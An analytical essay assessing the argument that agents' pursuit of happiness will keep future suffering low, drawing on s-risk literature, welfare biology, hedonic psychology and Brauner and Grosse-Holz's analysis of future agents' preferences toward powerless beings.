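# Does the pursuit of happiness keep suffering low? Judging an argument for expecting few suffering risks

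## The argument, and what "low" could mean

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. This definition follows Sotala and Gloor (2017), who argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that such outcomes belong beside human extinction among the worst things that could happen to a civilisation. Earlier research on existential risks, which would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently wreck its prospects, had mostly treated extinction as the worst case. But many people think a person can suffer a fate worse than death, such as long torture with no chance of rescue, and Sotala and Gloor saw plausible ways for a whole civilisation to suffer one too.

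Future suffering could be vast because the future population could be. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star might support 10^25 minds, if minds can run on computers, and humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Even if only a tiny fraction of that population were unhappy, together they could suffer more than everything that has lived on Earth so far.

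A common reason to doubt that suffering risks are likely is that agents seek happiness and try to avoid suffering. Because they resist suffering wherever it occurs but don't resist happiness, one might expect suffering to be gradually eliminated. People can mean quite different things by this argument, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

### Three kinds of suffering outcome

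Sotala and Gloor distinguish three ways in which a future could go badly enough to worry about:

- **Astronomical suffering outcome.** At some point in time, a fraction of the population suffers so terribly, and the population is so large, that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- **Net suffering outcome.** At some point in time, lives dominated by suffering outnumber lives dominated by happiness.
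- **Pan-generational net suffering outcome.** Lives dominated by suffering outnumber the happy ones when one counts everybody who will ever live.

One future can fall under several of these headings, or under one but not another. A wretched century followed by ten thousand good ones would be a net suffering outcome but probably not a pan-generational one. A single planet with six billion miserable people and four billion happy ones would also be a net suffering outcome, but not an s-risk, because its total suffering would be modest compared with that in Earth's history. *S-risks* (2017), the text of a Foundational Research Institute talk, describes a universe in which a quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. That universe would contain suffering on an astronomical scale without being a net suffering outcome, because the happiness would outweigh it.

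Which of these outcomes someone could tolerate depends on their ethics. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept an astronomical or even a net suffering outcome if it were needed for a much larger amount of happiness elsewhere or later. Sotala and Gloor point out that the same utilitarian would want to avoid a pan-generational outcome under all circumstances, since no happiness would be left to outweigh the suffering.

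### The argument in steps

The case for expecting little suffering runs roughly as follows.

1. Agents seek happiness and avoid suffering, for themselves and for those they care about.
2. As agents gain power, through wealth, knowledge and technology, they get more of what they seek.
3. Nobody intrinsically wants things to go badly.
4. So suffering shrinks as power grows, and a civilisation powerful enough to fill galaxies will contain little of it.

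The claims about what agents want make up the *motivational asymmetry*, which holds that agents seek happiness and other goods for their own sake, while almost none seek suffering for its own sake. The argument needs the word "almost" because sadists exist.

Sotala and Gloor's paper contains most of the material for this argument, though neither they nor anyone they cite sets it out in quite this form. They trace one half of it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who remarked in 2003 that a civilisation able to colonise space on a massive scale would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living. Bostrom needed this assumption because he was arguing that every delay in settling the universe wastes an enormous number of potential lives, which is a loss only if those lives would have been good. His remark leaves open whether a civilisation able to make all its members' lives worth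 living would do so.

The other half of the argument is about motivation. Sotala and Gloor grant that a future optimised for what people value is more likely than one optimised for the opposite, because people want a good future for both selfish and altruistic reasons. This seems right, but it compares two extremes. In most imaginable futures, agents optimise for neither. They pursue profit, security, knowledge or status, and any suffering that results is *incidental*, a by-product. The motivational asymmetry only makes *deliberate* suffering rare, meaning suffering that someone brings about on purpose (though people also inflict it as punishment or to carry out a threat, without valuing it for its own sake).

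People who worry about s-risks often accept the motivational premise. The Foundational Research Institute, which made reducing s-risks its main focus, agreed in the 2017 talk that humans are very unlikely to create large numbers of suffering minds on purpose, or to build an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering. The speaker replied that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. People could create minds that suffer but cannot tell anyone, or two parties in a conflict could cause suffering that both regret.

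So the dispute is mostly over the step from the premises to the conclusion. The fact that nobody wants suffering does not imply that anybody will stop it. For suffering to shrink as power grows, the beings who suffer, or others who care about them, must hold a good part of the power and be able to end the suffering without giving up too much else they want. Where both conditions hold, suffering is *self-limiting*, meaning that it leads somebody to act to end it. Where the sufferers are *powerless beings*, such as farmed animals or (if they can suffer) digital minds that others use as tools, their own aversion to pain changes little, and the outcome depends on what the powerful want.

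### Bostrom's later doubt

After stating the argument, Sotala and Gloor challenge it, beginning with a paper by Bostrom. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004, cited by them as 2005) criticizes what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, that the past record of biological, cultural and technological progress gives good grounds for expecting further progress.

One of his objections is that luck may explain much of the record. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before intelligent observers evolved there. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long run of success, because only planets with such a run have observers. So our own long run is weak evidence that success was likely.

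His other objection concerns what comes next, and he gives two scenarios. In one, people copy their minds onto computers and then hire out their mental functions, buying arithmetic from one supplier and decisions from another, because specialised modules do the work more cheaply. Anyone who insists on keeping a whole mind loses ground to competitors who don't. Eventually there may be immense wealth and cleverness but no conscious being left to enjoy it. In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but those who do only repetitive work outcompete the rest, and humour, love, art and friendship disappear because they aren't profitable.

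This weakens the premise about power in two ways. First, the premise assumes a fixed set of agents whose power helps them get what they want. Under competition the population of agents changes, and those who spend resources on being happy may dwindle. Second, "power" could mean what a civilisation commands as a whole or what each of its members commands. Bostrom points out that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Minds that can copy themselves might double in number within days, which would drive average income down towards subsistence however rich the civilisation was as a whole.

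Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. With no outside competitors, it could protect ways of living that competition would otherwise eliminate. Bostrom acknowledges that it also concentrates risk, since a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does. Under a singleton, the argument about suffering would depend on what that one agency wants rather than on what agents in general want.

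Bostrom's paper undermines the confidence that powerful civilisations end up with what people value, but it is not a prediction of mass suffering. He recommends agnosticism about whether either scenario will happen, and suffering is not his subject. In the world of outsourced minds, nobody is left to feel anything, so there is no suffering. In the world of endless work, he says that life would be radically impoverished, but not that it would be agony. The prediction of low suffering could therefore still be correct, as it is in his first scenario, though that outcome is very bleak. Sotala and Gloor draw the more modest lesson that having the technology for a good civilisation does not guarantee that it will be used that way, and they add that a very advanced civilisation could even have negative value.

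### Other asymmetries

The word "asymmetry" turns up constantly in writing about suffering, usually as the name of an ethical claim.

The *moral asymmetry* is the claim that suffering matters more, morally, than an equal amount of happiness. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument for an extreme form of this claim, that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. The *procreation asymmetry* is the claim that we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable but no matching reason to create someone who would be happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* draws on a related contrast when it treats non-existence as free of moral problems. The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody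 is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

We can't infer from any of these how much suffering to expect. A classical utilitarian can accept the motivational asymmetry and reject the moral one. Someone else might think suffering matters far more than happiness and also expect very little of it. People can be tempted to wrongly infer that happiness matters as much as suffering because everybody seeks happiness, or that terrible suffering is likely because suffering is terribly important. Moral beliefs do bear on how much suffering to expect in one indirect way. They influence how people act, so if many powerful people came to give suffering extra weight, that would be a reason to expect less of it.

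### Small share, positive balance, small total

Suppose the argument works and suffering will be low. That could mean any of three things:

- **Small share:** only a small proportion of lives are miserable.
- **Positive balance:** happy lives outnumber miserable ones, or happiness outweighs suffering.
- **Small total:** the absolute amount of suffering is small, say in comparison with Earth's past.

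A positive balance rules out a net suffering outcome, but only a small total rules out astronomical suffering. Whether a small share of suffering means a small total depends on how many lives there are.

These can differ widely, for example in a future with 10^20 lives, of which one in a million is miserable and the rest are happy. The miserable share is 0.0001%, much lower than any human society has achieved. Sotala and Gloor's illustrative scale assigns +1 to a mostly happy life, −1 to a mostly unhappy one and 0 to never existing. On this scale, the balance is 99.9998% of what it would be if everyone were happy. It falls below zero only if one thinks each miserable life is about a million times as bad as a happy life is good, or holds a view like the one Mogensen describes, on which no number of happy lives would be enough to outweigh the miserable ones.

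But one millionth of 10^20 is 10^14, or a hundred trillion miserable lives. The usual estimates put the number of humans ever born at a little over 100 billion, so the miserable people in this overwhelmingly happy future would outnumber them several hundred to one.

The number of miserable lives is just the share multiplied by the population, so the two can trade off against each other:

| Population | Miserable share | Miserable lives | Compared with all humans ever born |
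|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^9 (about today's) | 1 in 10 (for illustration) | 8 × 10^8 | under 1% |
| 10^20 | 1 in a billion | 10^11 | about equal |
| 10^20 | 1 in a million | 10^14 | several hundred times |
| 10^25 (one star, on the estimate above) | 1 in a million | 10^19 | tens of millions of times |

The number of miserable lives rises by a factor of 125,000 from the first row to the third, even though the miserable share falls by a factor of 100,000. The share would have to fall to about one life in 125 billion to keep the number from rising.

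This is awkward for the argument, because power affects both factors. The wealth and technology that let people relieve suffering would also let a civilisation grow to 10^20 lives. The motivational asymmetry gives some reason to expect the share to fall, but no obvious reason to expect it to fall by a factor of ten billion, which is roughly how much the population would have grown. The argument can therefore be quite good evidence for a small share and a positive balance, but poor evidence for a small total.

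The comparison with humans ever born is also generous, since the definition of an s-risk refers to all suffering on Earth, including that of animals. Sotala and Gloor cite 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. At that rate it takes about 1,500 years to reach 10^14, and wild animals have existed for far longer. Whether the future in the example strictly counts as an s-risk therefore depends on how much one thinks animals suffer and how bad the hundred trillion lives are. With 10^25 minds around a single star, there is little doubt that it would count.

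Writers on s-risks mostly have the total in mind. Rozas, reviewing Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) in *Review of the book*, reports that Baumann defines s-risks by astronomical amounts of total suffering. But the Foundational Research Institute, in its introduction to the 2017 talk, defines "significant" suffering as significant relative to the suffering one expects in the future. By that standard alone, the less suffering someone expects, the less a catastrophe must add to count as significant, so an optimist could not dismiss s-risks simply by forecasting less suffering.

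A single consideration can also make suffering more likely to be low on one reading and less likely on another. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument about how much pleasure or pain a unit of energy can produce, which suggests that a slight benevolent bias would keep the balance positive. But they think the possibility of someone producing suffering just as efficiently, for instance to extort others, makes an astronomical suffering outcome more likely. Expecting the future to contain more happiness than suffering is therefore not enough to conclude that s-risks are unlikely.

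### Values and forecasts

How much the argument matters depends on why one cares about s-risks. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, breaks the case for prioritizing them into three parts: a focus on the long-term future, a focus on suffering over other goals, and a focus on the worst outcomes. He says the focus on suffering can rest on normative or empirical grounds. Normative grounds concern how much weight reducing severe suffering deserves compared with, for example, creating more happy lives, while empirical grounds concern how the future will go and what can be done about it.

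Two people might both put s-risks first for different reasons. One thinks happiness and suffering are equally important but expects the future to be dreadful. The other expects a mostly splendid future but thinks that extreme suffering outweighs almost any amount of happiness. An argument that happiness will greatly exceed suffering should greatly weaken the first person's reason for prioritizing s-risks. The second person can accept the argument and still put s-risks first, because they worry about the total amount of suffering, which could be large even if there is far more happiness. Only an argument that the total will be small would address that worry. Baumann makes the more general point that only strongly suffering-focused views will still put suffering first if the future looks good, whereas a much wider range of views will do so if a moral catastrophe looks likely.

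He also considers the motivational asymmetry as a forecast. On this argument, many people try to do good, few apart from malevolent actors deliberately want to cause harm, and better technology should make it easier to get what we want without causing suffering. He calls this only weak evidence because the future is so uncertain, and he thinks pessimism is more plausible once we take nonhuman animals into account.

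Even a much stronger forecast would worry some people who focus on the worst outcomes. Baumann compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as now, and a future in which an s-risk comes true. He suggests that the gap between the last two is far larger than the gap between the first two. If an s-risk meant a thousand times as much suffering as a future like the present, a 1% chance of it would contribute ten times as much expected suffering as a certainty of things staying as they are. The motivational asymmetry would have to lower the probability well below 1% before the worst case stopped accounting for most of the expected suffering. Baumann is wary of this reasoning when the probabilities are tiny, and he endorses a moderate rather than exclusive focus on worst cases.

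A forecast of how much happiness and suffering there will be is not enough to set priorities. Baumann prefers to ask how much suffering an extra unit of effort could prevent, compared with how much good it could do elsewhere. A likely disaster that nobody can influence would rank low by that measure. Preventing one disaster can also make another more likely. Partly for that reason, Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering together with extinction and the loss of possible positive value. Trading these off requires value judgments that a forecast cannot provide.

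## Does avoiding suffering keep an agent's own suffering low?

The argument's first premise is easiest to believe when a creature is looking after itself. A dog steps on a thorn, its paw hurts, it pulls the thorn out with its teeth, and the pain fades. Next time it may avoid that bush. If every creature did this with everything that hurt it, we might expect each to suffer fairly little, even if no one else cared about it.

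### From harm to relief

The feedback loop has four steps. Something damages the animal's body or threatens to. The animal feels pain, which takes over its attention and makes it want the pain to stop. It then acts, for example by pulling away, fleeing or resting a limb. If that works, the pain eases, and the animal becomes more likely to avoid the cause in future.

In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) suggests why such a loop would evolve. He argues that an animal with fixed responses to everything has no use for feelings, but one that can choose needs some reason to choose what helps it survive and breed. In his account, natural selection supplied that reason by making activities such as eating when hungry feel good and injuries feel bad.

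This loop reduces an animal's suffering compared with what it would go through if it never reacted. But the suffering that remains needn't be small, because pain is a control signal. A working thermostat still switches the heating on every cold night, and an animal that forages well still gets hungry every day, because hunger makes it forage. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an essay on the welfare of wild animals, distinguishes background states like hunger from pains that teach a lesson. A burn can teach an animal to avoid fire, after which it needn't get burned again. Hunger can't fade in this way, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Fear similarly keeps prey animals watchful even when no predator is near.

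The essay also argues that background states should lean towards the negative, because a body can be out of order in many ways (too cold, thirsty, ill, in danger) and just right in only a few. This is suggestive, but we can't infer from the number of ways to go wrong how much time an animal spends in them. An animal that is good at correcting problems might be comfortable for most of the day.

Ng asks a more basic question, which is why suffering exists at all. Selection could have made starving slightly enjoyable and eating very enjoyable, and we would still have looked for food because of the difference. His answer is that feelings require energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling requires more than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a feeling of strength x requires x² units of the body's resources. A gap of 10 between how success and failure feel then requires 100 units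 if it consists entirely of enjoyment, but only 50 if it consists of 5 units of enjoyment and 5 of suffering. If Ng is right, selection favors keeping some suffering even in creatures that pleasure alone could have motivated.

### What agents want

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote that nature has put mankind under two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure. As a claim about motivation, this is *psychological hedonism*, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. If it were true, the first premise would be about as strong as a claim about motives can be.

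The classic objection comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. He pointed out that much of our pleasure comes from getting things we already wanted. Someone who enjoys revenge must first want their enemy to suffer, and someone who desired only pleasure would find little to take pleasure in. So people must want some things other than pleasure. A hedonist can reply that we keep such desires only because satisfying them has felt good in the past. That may be true of many desires, but it is a less plausible explanation of why a prisoner would endure torture rather than reveal where his fellow soldiers are.

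The argument about future suffering doesn't need psychological hedonism, though. The premise could mean any of these:

- A suffering agent has at least some desire for its suffering to stop.
- Agents usually take the opportunities they have to end their own severe suffering, unless something they care about more is at stake.
- Agents keep their own suffering as low as they can.

The weakest version is almost certainly true, but it predicts little, because other desires can outweigh the desire for relief. The strongest version is false of the prisoner and of marathon runners. The argument depends on the middle version, and also on agents having such opportunities and recognising them, which depends on their circumstances and abilities rather than their motives.

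Some people doubt that agents pursue pleasure at all. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* suggests that people may act mainly to relieve needs and cravings that bother them. On this model, people still resist suffering, as the premise says, but what looks like the pursuit of happiness is an attempt to escape discomfort. A busy and successful life could therefore contain a good deal of discomfort.

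### Where the loop breaks

Avoidance most obviously fails when the animal can't do anything about the cause of its suffering. A monkey can groom ticks out of its fur but can't remove a worm from its gut, and the worm often benefits from keeping its host alive. Many long-lived animals develop arthritis in old age, when they have already reproduced and selection hardly acts on them. In such cases the pain can continue for years without helping the animal. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* adds that chronic bliss is less common in nature than chronic pain. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, whereas one in permanent bliss would probably neglect what it needs to survive.

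Agents also misjudge what will make them suffer. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, gives the example of someone who injects drugs with a needle that may carry HIV. The expected suffering outweighs the immediate pleasure, but it is years away. Tomasik also reports that he often can't recall how awful his own worst experiences felt, and a person who has forgotten how bad something was has less reason to avoid it.

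People may also err in the other direction. Sotala and Gloor cite a study in which most of the severely ill hospital patients surveyed rated being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They note that such ratings are predictions about a condition, not reports from people living with it. Someone who overestimates how bad a condition would be may give up a lot to avoid a life they would have found bearable.

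#### Wanting without liking

Even an agent with good foresight may be driven towards things it doesn't enjoy. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* collects experiments in which wanting doesn't match liking. In one, people chose solutions containing small amounts of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure from the morphine. In another, people worked for drug solutions that they said gave them no pleasure.

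The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found something similar in rats, whose facial expressions indicate whether they like a taste. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made expressions of pleasure when given sugar, but no longer tried to get it. Rats given amphetamine pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets without appearing to like the pellets any more than before. Stimulating the motivational system in another way made rats eat a lot while their faces showed dislike.

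Shriver thinks suffering is different, and argues that nobody can suffer without some desire for the suffering to end. His evidence comes from two brain areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which seem to produce the unpleasantness of pain rather than the bare sensation. Patients with damage to parts of the anterior cingulate say they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Rats avoided a harmless place where researchers had stimulated their anterior cingulate, and did not avoid a painful place where researchers had suppressed it.

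Part of Shriver's conclusion is true by definition, since he doesn't count an experience as suffering unless it is unpleasant. He also grants that later neuroscience could overturn the rest. But if he is roughly right, the motivational asymmetry's claim that agents try to escape suffering holds up well. Its claim that they pursue what makes them happy is weaker, because an agent could spend its life getting what it wants and enjoy little of it.

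#### Gains fade faster than losses

When agents do get something they enjoy, the benefit may not last. People's happiness tends to drift back towards its usual level after a change in their lives, a tendency known as the *hedonic treadmill*. Early accounts treated good and bad changes much alike, so lottery winners and accident victims would both end up roughly as happy as they were before. Bad changes now appear to have more lasting effects. Sotala and Gloor, drawing on a 2010 review by the psychologist Sonja Lyubomirsky, report that on average people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost from marriage or a new job disappears almost completely, given enough time.

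This makes avoiding losses more valuable than pursuing gains, but many of the lasting losses are hard to avoid, even for people who learn to try. For example, when two people marry and stay together, one will usually outlive the other.

These averages measure changes from where people started, so they don't show that most lives are unhappy. Sotala and Gloor also cite research on people living in slums, who reported lower life satisfaction than richer people but higher than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and was glad about her marriage. Sotala and Gloor are cautious about this finding because it mainly concerns how people judge their lives, and someone can judge their life satisfactory while often feeling bad.

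### Bad is stronger than good

Slow recovery from losses fits a broader pattern. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on everyday events, traumas, close relationships, learning and many other topics, and concluded that bad events generally affect people more than good ones. The number of negative interactions between partners predicts the success of a marriage much better than the number of positive ones, and people spend more time thinking about bad things that happened to them than about good ones. The effect remained when researchers controlled for other explanations, such as bad events being more noticeable or more informative, and the review found hardly any exceptions. In the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the review's authors said that no genuine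 exception had turned up since.

Shriver describes a diary study that measured feelings more directly. Participants recorded their emotions and the day's events for 56 days, and independent raters judged how good or bad each event would be for an average person. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, participants reported significantly more negative feeling than positive.

There is a plausible evolutionary reason for this. Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with the observation that the worst single event for an animal costs it all its future offspring, while the best wins it perhaps one chance of a pregnancy. One could object that some of our ancestors gained enough power to have an enormous number of children, which might be a bigger change in reproductive success than dying. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers this objection and replies that such success takes many separate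 events, whereas a single death rules out all of them. So moment to moment, avoiding the worst probably mattered more than attaining the best. (A mind that somebody designed wouldn't have to share this history.)

These findings compare one bad event with one good event of similar size, so they don't show that people suffer more than they enjoy. The balance of a life also depends on how many events of each kind it contains. Shriver notes that many people have far more mildly pleasant experiences than unpleasant ones, and that most people in normal situations feel mildly good. As the title of the interview suggests, bad can be stronger than good while most people's lives are happy. The findings do give us a reason to expect the worst moments of a life to outweigh the best, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks extreme suffering deserves extra weight.

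### Ng's argument about short lives

Many animals die before they have had enough good moments to make up for their worst one. According to figures Ng cites, a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and an eastern oyster 500,000 to a million. If the population is stable, on average only about one daughter of each mother survives to breed. Most of the others starve or get eaten, usually well before they are old enough to mate. Ng finds it hard to believe that such a life contains more enjoyment than suffering, if the animal can feel anything at all.

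He uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on a population. Suppose each adult has ten young and three survive. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and a life cut short is worth −1, the ten lives total 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. The animals may try equally hard to avoid pain in both cases. The sign changes because of the birth rate, and natural selection favors the birth rate that leaves the most surviving offspring, regardless of their welfare.

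Ng also gave a mathematical argument for what he called the Buddhist Premise, that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. Let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds in breeding, S the suffering of one that fails, and n the number of failures for each success. In the model, selection makes the gap between success and failure (E + S) as wide as it can with a given amount of resources. For each success, the species uses resources on one animal's enjoyment but on n animals' suffering. Selection therefore limits suffering until the last unit of resources used on a failing animal's suffering produces n times as much feeling as the last unit used on a successful animal's enjoyment. Because of diminishing returns, S is then smaller than E.

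Ng saw this and called it a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. But he thought the reduction in S would always be too small to offset the number of failures, so that n × S would still exceed E.

That step was wrong, as Ng himself acknowledged in a later paper with the economist Zach Groff. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, show that the result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the amount of feeling equals its cost raised to some power below 1, and that ten animals fail for each one that succeeds. Setting the successful animal's enjoyment at 1, the model gives:

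| Feeling = cost to the power of | Suffering per failure | Suffering of all ten failures | Which is greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 3.2 | suffering |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 1 | equal |
| 3/4 | 0.001 | 0.01 | enjoyment |

Returns diminish in every row, which is all Ng assumed in the original argument. But suffering is guaranteed to exceed happiness only if returns diminish so fast that even the *square* of the function has diminishing returns. Groff and Ng know of no biological evidence on whether returns diminish that fast, so they recommend agnosticism.

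They also try a logarithmic function, because people notice differences in proportion to size (the difference between 100 cm and 110 cm lines is about as noticeable as that between 10 cm and 11 cm lines) and because reported life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. They call this evidence suggestive but far from confirmatory. With this function, animals that selection limits to weak feelings have more enjoyment than suffering, and those with more intense experiences tend to have more suffering.

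The correction matters because many writings on wild animals cite Ng's original paper, often alongside other sources that rely on it, according to Freitas-Groff (2019) in *How much do wild animals suffer*. He says the paper may therefore have influenced people without their realising it. But he is clear that the new paper doesn't show that enjoyment predominates.

*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* criticises the opposite mistake of assuming that wherever an early death is nearly certain, selection will have made it hurt less. The assumption is plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have little use for protecting their limbs, but much less plausible for sea turtles. Sea turtles have hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor may live for another 50 to 80 years and needs to learn from pain throughout. Selection doesn't delay the capacity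 for pain until after the dangerous first weeks, so a hatchling in a bird's beak may well suffer as much as an adult would. The essay also quotes Groff, who agrees that such reasoning is very speculative and deserves relatively low weight.

So the models don't show whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. But they still weaken the first premise. Every feeling animal in them has the motive that the premise describes, yet the balance of enjoyment over suffering can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on birth rates and on how much of the body's resources feelings use. The premise is more plausible for long-lived animals that have some control over their surroundings, including most adult humans.

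### Where zero lies

All these comparisons assume that we know which experiences count as suffering. Tomasik questions this by imagining a simple learning agent, a program that tries different actions and repeats those that bring higher rewards. Every reward is a number between 0 and 1. If we call 0.5 neutral, a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure of 0.2, which can offset the pain of 0.2 from a reward of 0.3. But we could also call 1 neutral, in which case nearly everything the agent experiences is suffering, or 0, in which case it never suffers.

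Suppose the agent receives rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Its balance is +0.4 if the neutral point is 0.5, but −0.4 if the neutral point is 0.7. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which neutral point is right, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves its preferences between actions unchanged, at least if it can't affect how long it keeps running. An agent that learns to get 0.6 where it used to get 0.3 is better off wherever the neutral point is, but it may have moved from misery to contentment or only from severe suffering to mild suffering.

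The neutral point may be less indeterminate in living creatures. Ng's point that feelings use resources suggests that neutral is the state in which the body uses none on them, although nobody knows how to measure that in a tadpole. People can also tell us when things are bad, and several countries let some people choose to die rather than live with certain conditions. Sotala and Gloor take such choices as evidence that some states are worse than death, at least in the judgement of those who make them. For most animals we have only their behaviour to go on, which makes the neutral point hard to locate, because an animal will work to get from a bad state to a less bad one just as it will work to get from a good state to a better one.

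## Do those with power want others not to suffer?

The argument for expecting little suffering needs a further premise about what powerful agents want for others, because a creature's efforts to avoid its own pain, however strong, don't protect anyone else. For example, a pig that hates its crate can't open it. The farmer can, but he doesn't feel the pig's misery, so he will open the crate only if that misery costs him money, the law requires him to, or he cares about the pig.

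The premise that those with power want others not to suffer could mean that they care whether others suffer, or only that they have no wish to hurt them. The evidence for the second, weaker claim is much better, and people easily mistake it for evidence of the first. For example, most farmers have no wish to hurt their pigs, but this doesn't show that they care whether the pigs suffer.

### Parallel, orthogonal and opposite preferences

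Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) give a systematic version of the premise in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They wanted to know whether preventing human extinction improves the long-term future. The answer depends on what our descendants, or whatever replaces them, would do with the space they settled.

They begin by separating two kinds of preference. A preference is *self-regarding* if it depends on how the agent expects to be affected by the outcome, and *other-regarding* if it doesn't. Parents, for example, would want their children to be happy even if they were never going to find out. Other-regarding preferences can also be hostile. A soldier who wants the enemy dead out of hatred, with nothing to gain, has an other-regarding preference, but if he wants them dead so that his side can take their land, his preference is self-regarding.

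Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare the other-regarding preferences of future agents with our "reflected" preferences, meaning the ones we would have after thinking about morality under ideal conditions. The two can point in the same direction, in unrelated directions, or in opposite ones:

| Direction | What future agents value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | what we would value on reflection | they want all minds to be happy |
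| Orthogonal | things we are neutral about, while being neutral about what we value | they want as many paperclips as possible |
| Opposite ("anti-parallel") | exactly what we would consider bad | they want minds to be in agony |

Most real preferences would fall somewhere between these, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect very few to lie near the opposite end. They argue that if future agents care about moral reflection, they will probably be better at it than we are, because they will have more time, intelligence and knowledge of what other beings' experiences are like. Their conclusions should then overlap with the ones we would reach. If future agents don't care about reflection, their values may drift, or an AI with goals of its own may take over. But there are so many possible things to want that preferences formed independently of ours are far more likely to be irrelevant to ours than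 exactly contrary. For example, if we want some class of beings to be free, future agents could easily not care about those beings, but it would be strange for them to want those beings in particular to be unfree.

If we picture values as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen at random is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any other you name. This is a good argument that values which arise independently of ours are unlikely to be directly opposed to them. It's a weaker argument about hatred and revenge, which don't arise independently. Someone who hates you or wants revenge on you wants whatever you would hate, so their preferences oppose yours however many other things they could have wanted.

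So the argument that few humans have opposite preferences has to rest on evidence about humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most people would prefer everyone to be happy if nothing else changed, whereas few have a general preference for suffering. They also note that laws commonly forbid hurting people and hardly ever forbid helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to torment some powerless group and the other 95% objected, fewer than 5% would do it, because the majority would make it a crime. They admit that the balance of good and ill will is hard to quantify.

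In a footnote, they do make what they call a wild guess that future agents will, on average, spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on directly contrary ones. Even with this very favourable ratio, the total spent on cruelty could be large. If agents in a galaxy of 100 billion stars spend 99% of their resources on things that are neither kind nor cruel, and divide the last 1% in the ratio of 40 to 1, cruelty gets the resources of about 24 million stars. Since the guess is an average over possible futures, it might instead represent a small chance of something much larger, with most futures containing no such cruelty at all.

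#### Would concern for others survive?

People's present concern for others might also disappear under competition, as art and friendship do in one of Bostrom's scenarios. Altruism probably evolved because our ancestors couldn't calculate which favours would benefit them, and enjoying helping others worked well enough as a substitute. An agent that can make this calculation doesn't need the feeling and can cooperate exactly as much as serves its interests.

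Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer by citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that selection among agents who plan far ahead favors patience over selfishness. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy beings has as much reason as anyone to survive and gather resources first. Carl Shulman adds that such agents would be only very slightly worse competitors than agents who care about nothing but expanding. Tomasik thinks the argument may be valid but gives it little weight, because humane values have only mild control over the world now and he would be surprised if they had much more later.

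Christiano's point also applies to any patient agent, whatever its goals. An agent that wants to cover galaxies in monuments would fare as well as one that wants to fill them with joy. His argument is a reason to think that some long-term goals will survive, but we would need a separate reason to think those goals will be kind.

### Powerful agents and powerless beings

For Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the prospects of those who run the future are very different from the prospects of everyone else in it.

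*Powerful agents* have the tools to satisfy their self-regarding preferences and probably have some goodwill towards each other. The main danger to them is conflict, such as a war in which the losers lose more than the winners gain. But compromise usually benefits all sides, and a civilisation that has avoided extinction long enough to settle space is presumably quite good at it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the total welfare of powerful agents to be positive. The inference from coordination is a little quick, since a dictatorship can be very well coordinated and miserable for most of its subjects, although those subjects would count as powerless on this scheme.

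*Powerless beings* exist because agents find them useful. They might be farmed animals, insects that settlers release to make a planet habitable, robots that can feel, or minds simulated for research or entertainment. If computers can support feeling, agents could make enormous numbers of such minds, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think these could outnumber the powerful many times over. If their owners were indifferent, their welfare would depend on side effects and on how they feel by default, which nobody knows for designed minds.

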